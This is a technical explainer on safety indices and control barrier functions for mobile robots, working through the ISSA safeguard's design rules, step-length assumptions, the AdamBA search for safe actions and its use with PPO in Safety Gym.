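The training runs used k = 0.375 around hazards of size 0.05 and k = 0.5 around hazards and pillars of size 0.15. The simulated robot can brake at 2.5 m/s², so these values satisfy the rule only if its speed relative to an obstacle stays below about 0.94 m/s in the first case and 1.25 m/s in the second. With n = 1, the rule does not depend on the obstacle's size, so it does not justify using a different k around larger obstacles.

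One drawback of setting η to zero is that a robot starting with φ above zero only has to keep φ from increasing, so it may never get back to safety. For longer time steps, Zhao and colleagues derive another rule, in which η is positive.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Zhao and colleagues describe the assumptions behind the rule as easy to meet in practice. That is true of some of them.

The proof allows any number of obstacles but assumes that at most one is critical (φ ≥ 0) at a time. It therefore does not cover a robot driving at speed towards the middle of a doorway between two pillars, because both pillars become critical together. Turning away from one pillar then means turning towards the other, but braking still works. With n = 1 and a k that satisfies the rule, full braking without steering stops φ from rising for both pillars. The robot still gets through the doorway, but more slowly.

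A safe action is harder to guarantee when obstacles move. Suppose one person walks towards the robot from the front and another from behind, in a corridor too narrow to turn aside. Backing away from the first brings the robot closer to the second, and there may be no action that keeps both values of φ from rising.

The choice of obstacle used to compute φ also matters. Chen and colleagues use the closest one and leave joint treatment of several obstacles to future work. If a robot moves at 2 m/s with one pillar 1 m to its side and another 1.4 m straight ahead, then with k = 0.5 the closer pillar has φ = −0.45 and the one ahead has φ = 0.15. A safeguard based only on the closest pillar would miss the dangerous one. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest φ.

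The design also assumes that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning within its limits, whatever its speed. Zhao and colleagues expect most wheeled or tracked robots with independently driven wheels to satisfy this assumption. In their simulator, the motors reach the requested values within 6 milliseconds.

Taken literally, however, this contradicts their assumption that the speed always stays between 0 and v_max, since a robot cannot accelerate at top speed or brake at rest. The contradiction does not affect the rule above when obstacles stand still, because the derivation uses braking only when the robot is moving towards the obstacle and never uses forward acceleration. In the other cases the robot keeps its speed, which is always possible.

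If the obstacle moves, the contradiction does matter, because v is then the relative speed. When a person walks towards a parked robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot cannot brake because it is already stopped. It would have to reverse fast enough to keep a safe distance. Designers can allow for some of this by including the person's speed in v_max, although no choice of k helps a robot that cannot reverse. For a robot at 2 m/s and a person at 1.5 m/s, v_max is 3.5 m/s, the minimum k rises to about 0.88, and the robot starts to slow down 3.6 m from the person.

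### Indices for other machines

The derivation depends on having one distance and one angle. An arm with several joints has no such simple worst case. Zhao, He and Liu left safety indices for settings other than a flat floor to future work in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 version of the ISSA paper. Most later methods assume the system's equations are known instead of treating it as a black box.

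If the system's equations are known, a computer can search for the weights. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) requires that wherever φ is zero, some action within the limits lowers it. Sampling cannot prove this because it must hold at infinitely many states. The paper instead describes the set of all counterexamples, which are states within the robot's limits where φ is zero and no allowed action lowers it, and proves that the set is empty.

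The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a number x satisfies both x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. Adding the two gives −1 ≥ 0, so no such x exists. The Positivstellensatz extends this to any system of polynomial conditions. If the system has no solution, the conditions can always be combined into a similar contradiction by multiplying them with one another and with sums of squares, which are never negative, and adding the results. To handle sines and cosines, the method replaces sin θ and cos θ with new variables x₁ and x₂ and adds the condition x₁² + x₂² = 1.

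The program searches for the index's weights and the proof's multipliers at the same time. To keep the search manageable, Zhao and colleagues use plain numbers for most of the multipliers. The program can therefore miss an index that exists, but any solution to its conditions proves that the index works.

In tests on simulated arms with 2 to 14 joints that had to keep clear of a wall, finding an index took less than half a second on average, even with 14 joints. Each index was then tested in 1,000 trials in which the nominal action was always the most dangerous one, and the safeguard found a safe action every time. But the solver found an index in only 34.7% of attempts with 14 joints, compared with 99.5% with two and 91.6% with ten. An arm with 14 joints has 28 state variables, far too many for the grid that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability needs.

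They also applied it to a vehicle on a flat floor with a top speed of 1 m/s and maximum braking of 1 m/s². For an index with n = 1, the rule derived above gives a minimum k of 1. Over 1,000 runs, the smallest k that the program found was 1.0001. This supports the hand derivation and suggests that the rule's minimum is no higher than an index of this form needs.

Chen and colleagues extended the method to limits that change with the state, which removes the contradiction about top speed. Their example is a four-legged robot, modeled as a simple vehicle, that can accelerate from rest but not at full speed. The earlier method covered only states where φ is exactly zero. They also require φ to fall by a fixed minimum rate wherever it is zero or above, so that a robot that starts in an unsafe state returns to safety in finite time.

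In the simulated test, every run reached the safe set and none left it again. But the test was easy, because the simulated robot could go from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards in a single step of 0.01 seconds. That is an acceleration of 200 m/s², about 20 times that of gravity, and with braking that strong, a k of 0.01 was enough. The result confirms that the calculation works, but it is weak evidence about robots with ordinary brakes. The method also scales badly, because the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of motors and with the number of conditions that bound the state.

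An index can stop working when the machine changes. If a heavy load cuts the example robot's braking from 4 to 2 m/s², the minimum k doubles from 0.5 to 1. With the old k, φ rises at top speed even under full braking. *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) starts from the same kind of proof and adjusts the weights step by step while the robot is running, so the designer does not have to solve the whole problem again for each new load.

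Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards systems whose equations are unknown or too complicated for such proofs. *Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains a neural network to translate the robot's state into variables whose motion is nearly linear. It then trains the index on states where the safety condition is hard to meet. If the actions enter the equations linearly and their limits form a shape with flat sides, checking the corners of that shape is enough to tell whether a safe action exists in a given state. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) learns a function of this type from recorded one-step transitions, so far for systems with two state variables.

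Two other papers start from a backup controller, such as a routine that brakes to a stop. The robot can always stay within the set of states from which this routine keeps it safe, because following the routine is always a safe action. The set may be small because it depends on one routine, and *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets from several routines. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses sum-of-squares methods to compute such a set.

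## The transition condition the index must meet at every step

A well-designed index ensures that some safe action exists in every state. The safeguard also has to judge the particular action that the policy proposes. ISSA does this with one inequality, the transition condition:

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

As before, f(x, u) is the state one time step after action u in state x, and η ≥ 0 is the required decrease in the index per step. The actions that meet the condition in a given state form the safe action set.

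### Inside and outside the set

When φ(x) is zero or negative, the right side of the condition is zero, so any action that leaves φ at or below zero passes, even if φ jumps from −0.8 to 0. When φ(x) is positive, φ has to fall by at least η, or to zero or lower if φ(x) is already below η. With η = 0.05, a robot at φ = 0.5 has to reach 0.45 or lower, and a robot at φ = 0.03 has to reach zero or lower.

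Control barrier functions cover both cases with one formula. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the version for discrete time steps, which in terms of φ is

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − κ) φ(x),

where κ is now a fraction per step, above 0 and at most 1. With κ = 0.1, a robot at −0.8 may rise only to −0.72 in the next step and to −0.648 in the one after, whereas ISSA, like the safe set algorithm, lets it go straight to zero.

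The two conditions also differ for a robot that starts outside the set. The barrier condition requires φ to shrink by at least a tenth per step, so a robot that starts at φ = 0.5 reaches 0.17 or lower after ten steps and 0.003 or lower after fifty, but the condition never requires φ to reach zero. ISSA's condition with η = 0.05 brings φ to zero within ten steps. If κ is 1, the two conditions agree inside the set, but the barrier condition then requires a robot outside to return in a single step, which is usually impossible.

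Early barrier conditions were stricter. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) starts from one under which φ may never rise, even deep inside the set, so a robot could not drive straight towards an obstacle at constant speed even from ten metres away. The paper relaxes this condition to let φ rise inside the set as long as the state does not cross the boundary, and ISSA's condition relaxes it as far as possible.

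### Why a robot that starts inside stays inside

Forward invariance follows from the condition. If φ(x) ≤ 0 at some step, the right side of the condition is zero, so φ ≤ 0 after the step as well. The same argument applies to every later step.

The argument relies on two facts, that a safe action exists and that the safeguard finds it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) has a separate term for each. A set is control invariant if every state in it has some action that keeps the system in the set. It is forward invariant under a controller that always picks such an action. The design of the index provides control invariance, and ISSA's search turns it into forward invariance. Both properties also depend on f, because the condition limits the state that the simulator predicts.

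The states with φ ≤ 0 are not all safe, however. Take the index from the previous section with σ = 0.05 m, d_min = 0.5 m and k = 0.5 s, and a robot that is 0.4 m from an obstacle's centre and moving away at 0.5 m/s. Its index is

0.05 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.1,

although it overlaps the obstacle by 10 cm. A robot cannot be inside a solid pillar, but it can be inside one of Safety Gym's hazards, which are circles on the floor. This is why the guarantee from Zhao and colleagues also requires φ₀ ≤ 0.

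Using the smaller set requires a proof that the robot cannot leave it by getting too close to the obstacle while φ stays negative. The margin σ prevents this in continuous time, because a robot on the edge with φ ≤ 0 is already moving away, here at 0.1 m/s or more. A robot that starts with φ ≤ 0 but overlaps the obstacle also moves away, at more than 0.1 m/s, so it clears a 10 cm overlap in less than a second.

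### What goes wrong when a step takes time

The argument about the edge assumed that the safeguard can react at every instant. A real controller picks an action and holds it until the next step. Safeguards that work with rates of change, such as a quadratic program, check only the start of that interval. The index at its end is

φ(next) = φ + φ′ Δt + ½ φ″ Δt² + …,

where Δt is the length of the step, φ′ is the rate of change of φ, and φ″ is the rate of change of φ′. A limit on φ′ controls only the second term. In continuous time the later terms vanish, but at a finite step they can decide the outcome.

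A barrier function can allow an action that raises the index, as in the example of the robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² in front of a wall. Its index is φ = d_min − d + v²/5, which is positive exactly when the robot can no longer stop in time. Suppose the robot is moving toward the wall at 0.5 m/s and is 1.05 m farther away than d_min, so φ = −1. A barrier function with κ = 1 per second then lets φ rise by up to 1 per second. Accelerating at 2.5 m/s² raises φ at exactly that rate, so the safeguard accepts the action.

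But φ″ is 5, because φ rises faster as the robot speeds up. If the controller holds the action for half a second, the first-order terms predict φ = −0.5. The omitted second-order term adds ½ × 5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the true value is 0.125. The robot is now moving at 1.75 m/s with 0.49 m left and needs 0.61 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. With steps of 0.05 s, the omitted term is only 0.006, because it shrinks with the square of the step length.

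Zhao and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind on a toy robot called a unicycle. Its state consists of its position and heading, and its action sets its speed and turning rate directly. There was one fixed obstacle, and the nominal policy simply drove forward at constant speed. The index was

φ = (sum of the two radii)² − (distance from the obstacle's centre to the robot's line of travel)²,

which is negative when the line of travel misses the obstacle.

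The simulation ran for 100 steps of 0.01 s. In one version, ISSA computed the effect of each action over the full 0.01 s, and the index fell steadily until it was below zero. In the other, ISSA computed the effect over 0.00001 s, which approximates the continuous-time condition, while the robot still held each action for 0.01 s. The index in this second version jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60.

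The jump came from turning, because driving straight keeps the robot on the same line and does not change this index. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes one way such jumps arise. In states where the action has almost no immediate effect on the index, a safeguard may compute a very large correction. That correction is right for an instant but overshoots when the controller holds it for a whole step. The toy index has such states: when the robot points almost straight at the obstacle's centre, a slight turn barely changes the index.

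The experiment is an extreme demonstration of the problem, since its two step lengths differ by a factor of 1,000 and it runs for only one simulated second. A positive value also doesn't mean a collision. This index is positive even when the robot drives directly away from the obstacle, because the line of travel extends backwards too.

Engineers who keep the rate condition can add a bound on how much φ may change before the next check. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) derives such a bound from the Taylor series, and *CBF-RL* (2025) does something similar for training simulators that update a robot's position in fixed steps. However, according to *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), methods of this type can put some safe states out of reach or use more force than necessary.

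The transition condition needs no such bound, because it uses the state that f returns after the whole step, with every term included. However, *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at the moments of checking, so a system could leave the safe set and return between two checks. For ISSA, a large enough margin σ prevents this.

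### A design rule for finite steps

The condition may be exact, but that does not ensure that any action meets it. The rule for choosing k in the previous section assumed extremely short steps and η = 0. For real step lengths, Zhao and colleagues fix n = 1, so that the index is φ = σ + d_min − d − k × (rate of change of d), and give two conditions:

σ > the largest distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one step,

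(η₀/Δt + v_max) / k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}.

As before, v_max is the top speed relative to the obstacle, and a_min and a_max are the limits on braking and acceleration. η₀ is a positive number that the designer picks. During operation, the safeguard sets

η = η₀ |cos α|,

where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the line to the obstacle. The paper's preprint prints the second condition without the division by k, but its proof uses the divided form. The units also require it, since η₀/Δt + v_max is a speed and the right side is an acceleration.

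The margin σ replaces the argument about the edge of the obstacle. If a robot starts a step in the covered set with more distance to spare than it can close in one step, it cannot reach the obstacle before the next check. Otherwise, it has less than σ to spare, and φ ≤ 0 means the distance must be growing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance keeps growing during the step. If a robot that was drifting away slowly turned back within the step, it would end the step approaching the obstacle with less than σ to spare. That would make φ positive, which the transition condition rules out.

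The condition on k follows from a robot that drives straight at an obstacle at top speed and brakes fully. Write b for the braking limit −a_min. Over one step the distance shrinks by v_max Δt − ½ b Δt², and the speed falls by b Δt. The index therefore changes by

v_max Δt − ½ b Δt² − k b Δt.

This must be −η₀ or lower. Leaving out the middle term, which only helps, gives k ≥ (η₀/Δt + v_max)/b.

Take the earlier example robot, with a top speed of 2 m/s and acceleration limits of ±4 m/s², steps of 0.05 s and η₀ = 0.01. The condition on k is

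k ≥ (0.01/0.05 + 2)/4 = 0.55.

The robot can approach by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m per step, so σ has to be above 0.1 m. Suppose it brakes fully from 2 m/s while heading straight for a pillar. It slows to 1.8 m/s and covers 0.095 m, which raises φ by 0.095. With k = 0.55, the lower speed reduces φ by 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. In total φ changes by −0.015, and η is 0.01 × |cos 0°| = 0.01, so full braking meets the transition condition. With k = 0.5, the smallest value under the continuous-time rule, φ would change by only −0.005, which would be enough for η = 0 but not for η = 0.01.

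Braking and accelerating act along the robot's heading, so at an angle α only a fraction cos α of their effect changes the distance to the obstacle. At 60°, full braking with α held constant lowers φ by 0.0075, half as much as at 0°, and η is also half as large, 0.005. η contains |cos α| because, with a constant η, braking and accelerating could not lower φ by the required amount at angles close to 90°, and the proof could not rely on them.

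When a robot faces away from the obstacle but is still too close, accelerating lowers φ, which is why a_max appears in the rule. The rule is stricter than necessary in this case, because the example robot needs to accelerate at only 0.36 m/s² to achieve the required decrease, and above 0.2 m/s it does not need to accelerate at all.

The changes leave the example robot less space to move in. At 2 m/s, φ now reaches zero 1.7 m from the pillar's centre, compared with 1.55 m for the continuous-time design with σ = 0.05. Most of the extra distance comes from η₀. If η₀ were zero, the condition on braking would be k ≥ v_max/b, as in continuous time. A larger η₀ brings a robot back to safety sooner but makes the safeguard intervene earlier. With η₀ = 0.05, for instance, k would have to be at least 0.75.

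### How long a step may be

The proof for finite steps also assumes that

a_min/2 + v_max/(4Δt) > (a_m + v_max w_m)(−a_min/v_max + w_m) Δt,

where a_m and w_m are the largest acceleration and turning rate in either direction. With a turning limit of 2 radians per second, the example robot meets this at 0.05 s, where the left side is 8 and the right side 1.6. At 0.1 s the left side is 3 and the right side 3.2, so the assumption fails. The longest permitted step is just under 0.098 s.

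Failing this test does not affect the proof that a safe action exists, because that proof relies on braking or accelerating with α held constant, not on the inequality. Zhao and colleagues use the inequality only to show that a fast robot always has a safe action that includes some turning, which matters for getting back into the set.

Another assumption becomes harder to meet as steps get longer. In continuous time, at most one obstacle may have φ ≥ 0 at any moment. With finite steps, φ for every other obstacle must also be far enough below zero that no action by the robot can make it positive within one step. The table shows how this changes for the example robot, with k = 0.55 and η₀ chosen so that φ falls by at least 0.2 per second when the robot heads straight for the obstacle.

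| Step length | σ must exceed | Rise in φ after one step of full acceleration straight at an obstacle, up to 2 m/s | Inequality for step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.02 m | 0.04 | holds |
| 0.05 s | 0.1 m | 0.2 | holds |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 0.4 | fails |

With a step length of 0.05 s, a second obstacle already counts as critical when its φ is −0.2. A cluttered room violates the assumption at any step length, and longer steps violate it sooner.

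For practical use they also suggest a stricter transition condition, which subtracts an extra margin σ*, slightly smaller than σ, from the right side. A robot that starts well inside the set can satisfy it. A robot outside the set would have to lower φ by η + σ* in a single step. In the example that is more than 0.11, about seven times the reduction from full braking at 2 m/s, so no action would satisfy the condition.

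### Getting back into the set

If η is positive, a robot that starts outside the set should return to it. But η is proportional to |cos α|, so it is zero when α is 90°. A robot that drives in a circle around an obstacle is always at 90° to it and stays the same distance away. If it circles at φ = 0.05, the condition requires only that φ doesn't rise, so the robot can circle outside the set forever.

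Zhao and colleagues prevent this with a convergence trigger, which runs after ISSA has picked an action, but only when φ is positive and |cos α| is very small. If the robot is moving at less than half its top speed, the trigger samples actions until it finds a safe one with substantial acceleration or braking. At higher speeds, it looks for a safe action that turns the robot substantially. The turn moves α away from 90°, so η is above zero again at the next step.

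The threshold for |cos α| is the smaller of √3/2 and half of Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest change in cos α that such a turn can cause in one step. A turn that starts below the threshold therefore always ends above it. Assume the example robot can always turn safely at its full 2 radians per second. The trigger accepts any turn at half that rate or more, so Δ_min is about 0.024. The threshold is then 0.012, so the trigger acts only when α is within 0.7° of a right angle.

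From this, Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on the time needed to return. In steps, it is

φ(x₀) / (η₀ × threshold) × (T + 1),

where φ(x₀) is the index at the start and T is the number of steps the robot may need to reach half its top speed. The paper gives T as v_max/min{−a_min, a_max}, which is a time in seconds. For the example robot it is 0.5 s, or 10 steps of 0.05 s, so T should be 10 instead of 0.5. A robot that starts at φ = 0.1 then returns within about 9,200 steps, which is more than seven minutes. The limit is finite, as the theorem requires, but too long to be of practical use. It assumes that the robot makes almost no progress in every step, and a robot heading straight for the obstacle would need at most ten steps.

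The argument also has a weak point when the robot is slow. If the robot is moving slightly toward the obstacle, the trigger makes it brake, so it can reach half its top speed only by reversing. The proof's assumptions exclude reversing because they define speed as zero or positive.

Zhao and colleagues tested the return in simulation. In each of 20 trials, they started two agents from the same unsafe state and followed them for 100 steps. One was trained with PPO alone, and the other used PPO with ISSA and the trigger. The protected agent returned to the user's safe set within 100 steps in every trial, while the PPO agent's cost fluctuated and the agent showed no tendency to return. This fits the theorem, and the return was much faster than the limit above would suggest. But the test didn't include ISSA alone, so it doesn't show what the trigger contributes. It also measured the cost, which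 depends on whether the robot is inside a hazard, so it doesn't show whether φ reached zero.

The main training runs, in which ISSA had no violations, used η = 0. They tested whether a robot that starts in the set stays there, and the guarantee of a return in finite time does not apply to them. They don't show how much reward a robot loses when η is positive, or whether ISSA's search still finds an action reliably when fewer actions meet the condition. The published settings for these runs list n, k and η but not σ, so a reader cannot check whether the margin was larger than one step's approach. With η = 0, a robot that ends up slightly outside the set, for instance because of a small simulator error, can stay there for the rest of the episode without failing the transition condition.

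## Finding the nearest safe action by querying a simulator

If the nominal action meets the transition condition, ISSA sends it to the robot unchanged. If not, ISSA looks for the closest action that does:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} and the limits of the motors and brakes.

Small corrections are better than large ones because the policy chose the nominal action for its reward.

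Without equations for the dynamics, ISSA cannot use a quadratic program and has to test actions one at a time. Testing every action would take too long. The simpler robot in Zhao and colleagues' experiments takes two numbers between −10 and 10, one for driving and one for turning. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about 40,000 such pairs. Their four-legged robot takes 12 numbers, and a grid with the same range and spacing in 12 dimensions would have more than 10²⁷ points.

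ISSA can ignore most of these points because the closest safe action always lies on the boundary of the safe action set. If an action has safe actions all around it, a small step towards the nominal action leads to another safe action that is closer, so the original action cannot be the closest. This holds for a set of any shape, even one in separate pieces.

### One direction by hand

ISSA searches for the boundary with adaptive momentum boundary approximation (AdamBA). AdamBA draws several random directions in the action space, starting from the nominal action. Along each direction, it takes a small step and tests the action there. While the tested action is unsafe, it doubles the step and tests again. Once it reaches a safe action, the boundary must lie between the last two points, and AdamBA halves that gap until it is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

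Suppose the policy proposes a driving value of 8, but only values up to 1.3 are safe. The search direction lowers the driving value and keeps the turning value fixed. The first step is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1.

| Query | Driving value | Safe? | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | No | |
| 2 | 6.5 | No | |
| 3 | 4.5 | No | |
| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | No | 0.5 and 2.5 |
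| 6 | 1.5 | No | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | Yes | 1 and 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.25 | Yes | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.375 | No | 1.25 and 1.375 |
| 10 | 1.3125 | No | 1.25 and 1.3125 |

Halving the gap six times shrinks it from 4 to 0.0625, and AdamBA returns the safe end, 1.25. With fixed steps of 0.5 and the same halving afterward, the search would take 17 queries instead of ten.

Each query simulates one step and then restores the simulator's state. With ten directions like this one, ISSA would do this 100 times to choose one action.

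Zhao and colleagues recommend a first step of 5 to 10% of the "state-space scale", by which they presumably mean the range of actions. That would be 1 to 2 for this robot, and a first step of 1 would save one query in the example. Their pseudocode also does not reset the step length between directions, so if followed literally, the next direction in the example would start with a step of 4 instead of 0.5.

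Doubling can jump over safe actions. If driving values from 5 to 6 were also safe, the search would go from 6.5 to 4.5 and end at 1.25, which is safe but makes the correction more than three times as large as necessary. If only values of −8 or lower were safe, the search would miss them. It would test −7.5, which fails, and then step to −23.5, which is outside the robot's range, and AdamBA drops any direction that leaves that range.

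### When every direction fails

If at least one direction leads to a safe action, ISSA uses the closest safe action it found. Otherwise it starts a second phase, a grid search that tests evenly spaced actions, with finer and finer spacing, until it finds a safe one. Zhao and colleagues call this action the anchor.

The anchor is safe but may be far from the nominal action, so ISSA runs AdamBA along the straight line between the two. The search starts at the nominal action, and its first step is a quarter of the distance to the anchor. Suppose again that only values of −8 or lower are safe, and the grid search has found −10. The nominal action is 8, so the distance is 18 and the first step is 4.5. The search tests 3.5, doubles the step, and tests −5.5. Both are unsafe, and the next step would leave the range.

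ISSA then searches back from the anchor towards the nominal action until it finds an unsafe action. Its first step leads to −5.5, which is already known to be unsafe. The boundary therefore lies between −10 and −5.5, and halving this interval six times gives a safe value of −8.03.

This works for any anchor. The forward search always tests the points a quarter and three quarters of the way to the anchor. The backward search begins by testing the three-quarter point again. If the forward search found nothing safe, that point is unsafe, so the backward search has one safe and one unsafe end from the start.

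The search returns a safe action on the boundary, but a neighbouring boundary point may be closer to the nominal action. The correction is therefore not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, or even a local optimum, although Zhao and colleagues call it one.

### How many directions to try

AdamBA finds the boundary along a single line to within the tolerance. Chance determines whether any line points towards the nearest part of the boundary, so the size of the correction depends on how many directions AdamBA tries.

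If the boundary is a straight line, a direction at an angle θ to the shortest route reaches it after 1/cos θ times the shortest distance. The best of three random directions in two dimensions is off by 45° on average, and a correction at that angle is 41% larger than necessary. With ten directions, the average falls to about 16°, and a correction at that angle is only 4% larger than necessary. In 12 dimensions, random directions are much less likely to point the right way. Even the best of 20 is typically almost 60° off, which makes the correction about twice as large as necessary.

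Larger corrections reduce reward. Zhao and colleagues trained the two-action robot in a room with four hazards. It earned 74% as much reward with three directions as with ten, and 83% as much with five. They saw no further improvement above ten directions. The search time grew in proportion to the number of directions, so searching three took 30% as long as searching ten. They ran this comparison in only one room and only with the two-action robot, for which ten directions already cover the action space well.

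They also measured how often the directions led to at least one safe action, in which case the grid search was unnecessary. The table gives averages over 200 calls in a room with one hazard.

| Robot | Directions | Time per call | Calls that needed no grid search | Safe actions found per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% | 1.2 |
| Two actions | 10 (used in training) | 0.076 s | 100% | 4.6 |
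| Two actions | 100 | 0.737 s | 100% | 25.7 |
| Four legs, 12 actions | 3 | 0.068 s | 80.2% | 2.0 |
| Four legs, 12 actions | 10 | 0.228 s | 92.5% | 5.1 |
| Four legs, 12 actions | 20 (used in training) | 0.461 s | 98.1% | 10.7 |
| Four legs, 12 actions | 100 | 2.190 s | 100% | 33.9 |

The four-legged robot has six times as many actions but needs only about twice as many directions for a high success rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the computation does not have to grow exponentially with the number of actions. The result is encouraging, but a call counts as a success even if the safe action is far from the nominal one. Also, 200 calls without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

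A failure adds a lot of computing time when a robot has many action dimensions. For the four-legged robot, a grid has 4,096 points with two values per dimension and 531,441 with three. Searching one direction takes about 23 ms for this robot, or about 2.3 ms per query if a direction needs ten queries, as in the worked example. At that rate, testing the whole grid would take about nine seconds with two values per dimension and 20 minutes with three.

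The published times show no sign of such delays. They grow in proportion to the number of directions, even with three, where a fifth of the calls needed the grid search. Either the grid search found an anchor almost immediately or the times leave it out.

### Fast enough for a real robot?

About 98% of the computing time goes into simulation. During training in a simulator, the search only makes training longer, because the simulated robot waits for it to finish. The training runs used 30,000 steps per iteration, so searching at every step would add 38 minutes per iteration for the two-action robot and almost four hours for the four-legged one. In practice ISSA would add less, because it searches only when the nominal action is unsafe.

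A real robot keeps moving while the computer searches. One search takes 0.076 s for the two-action robot and 0.461 s for the four-legged one. At the 10 ms control step used in Zhao and colleagues' unicycle experiment, those searches last more than seven steps and 46 steps. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 15 cm during the shorter search and 92 cm during the longer one.

The earlier example robot could work with a step of 0.076 s, below its limit of just under 0.098 s, though the margin σ would have to be above 15 cm. A step of 0.461 s would be far too long. Zhao and colleagues warn that the grid search may be too slow for real-time use and that the delays could make a robot move jerkily.

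To save time, several copies of the simulator can search different directions in parallel, because the directions are independent. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in which half the range of each action is safe, so with 12 actions only one combination in 4,096 is safe. The parallel version took nearly the same time however many directions it searched. With one processor per direction and no overhead, a call would take about 8 ms for the two-action robot and 23 ms for the four-legged one. These are best-case figures, because the parallel timings come only from the artificial problem. More processors would not shorten the search along a single direction, because AdamBA uses the result of each query to choose the next.

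The other remedy is a faster simulator. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the physics engine with a learned model. Simulation takes about 75 of the 76 ms, so the possible gain is large, but the learned model's errors would then affect the safeguard.

### Does the search always succeed?

Zhao and colleagues claim that if a safe action exists, ISSA finds one in a finite number of queries. The argument about the three-quarter point supports this once ISSA has an anchor, but the step of finding the anchor is weak. The proof assumes that any nonempty set of safe actions contains a small cube, or a small square if the action space has two dimensions. A grid whose spacing is smaller than the cube's side must then have a point inside the cube.

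But the safe action set can be too thin to contain a cube. With the smallest k that the continuous-time design rule allows, full braking at 4 m/s² is the only acceleration that passes when the example robot drives straight at a pillar at top speed. Turning has no effect at this angle, so the safe actions are full braking combined with any turning rate. They form a line along the edge of the robot's action range, and a line cannot contain a square. However fine the grid, it finds this line only if it includes points at the braking limit.

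The preprint requires only that the safe set is not a collection of isolated points, which does not exclude a line. The journal version requires a regular set, meaning that every point is in the set's interior or on the boundary of that interior. This would exclude a line, but Zhao and colleagues apply the condition to the states the user allows, not to the actions. The positions at least 0.5 m from the pillar form a regular set, but the safe action set can still be a line.

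The problem is less severe with finite time steps, because braking also shortens the distance the robot covers during the step. With a step of 0.01 s and k = 0.5, the example robot can keep φ from rising with any braking above about 3.96 m/s². A grid that leaves out the limits needs about 200 values between −4 and 4 m/s² to be sure of including one in this narrow range. With k = 0.6, which allows a wider range of braking, about a dozen values are enough. Designers can therefore avoid most of the difficulty by choosing k slightly above the minimum and including the limits of the motors and brakes in the grid.

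If no safe action exists, for instance because people are closing in on the robot from both sides, the grid search as written keeps refining its spacing forever, whereas a quadratic program solver would report that there is no solution. An implementation therefore needs a limit on the number of queries and a fallback action, such as full braking.

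## Training a policy behind the safeguard

ISSA's search picks a safe action for one state at a time, and during training ISSA runs at every step while the policy keeps changing. Zhao and colleagues combined it with PPO and called the combination PPO-ISSA. The policy proposes an action, ISSA passes it on or replaces it, the simulated robot carries out the resulting action, and PPO learns from the reward.

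### Which action PPO stores

PPO works in batches of steps, storing the state, action and reward for each step. A second neural network, the value network, estimates how much reward normally follows from each state. PPO makes an action more likely in similar states if it led to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if it led to less. In the Safety Gym runs, PPO counted no further gain from changing an action's likelihood once it had changed by 20%.

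When ISSA corrects an action, the engineers have to decide whether PPO stores the nominal action or the executed one. In the earlier example, the nominal action is the driving value of 8 that the policy proposes, and the executed action is the 1.25 that ISSA replaces it with.

If PPO stores the 8, the safeguard acts as part of the environment, where proposing 8 produces a gentle movement. PPO's calculations stay valid because the policy did produce the 8. But a proposal of 3 would also become 1.25 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy towards safe proposals.

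If PPO stores the 1.25, a good result makes the safe action likelier, and the policy gradually learns to make the corrections itself. However, PPO's formulas assume that the policy itself produced the stored action. Suppose the policy draws its driving value from a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, and so almost never produces 1.25. Moving the mean to 7.9 nearly doubles the likelihood of 1.25 but raises that of 7 by only 10%. A few corrected steps can therefore dominate an update, and PPO's estimate of how the update will affect the reward becomes unreliable.

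In describing their experiments, Zhao and colleagues do not specify which action PPO stored. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the safeguard as part of the environment, which amounts to storing the nominal action.

### PPO-ISSA in Safety Gym

Zhao and colleagues trained the two-action robot in eight settings. In six of them the robot drives to a goal, and in two it pushes a box to a goal. A new goal appears each time the robot succeeds. The obstacles are hazards, which the robot can drive into, or solid pillars. The reward is the distance gained at each step plus 1 for reaching the goal, and entering a hazard does not reduce the reward. The cost is the depth of intrusion into a hazard and 1 for each step in contact with a pillar.

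The experiments compared PPO-ISSA with plain PPO and three safe-learning baselines: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero. Each method was trained five times, with a different random seed each time.

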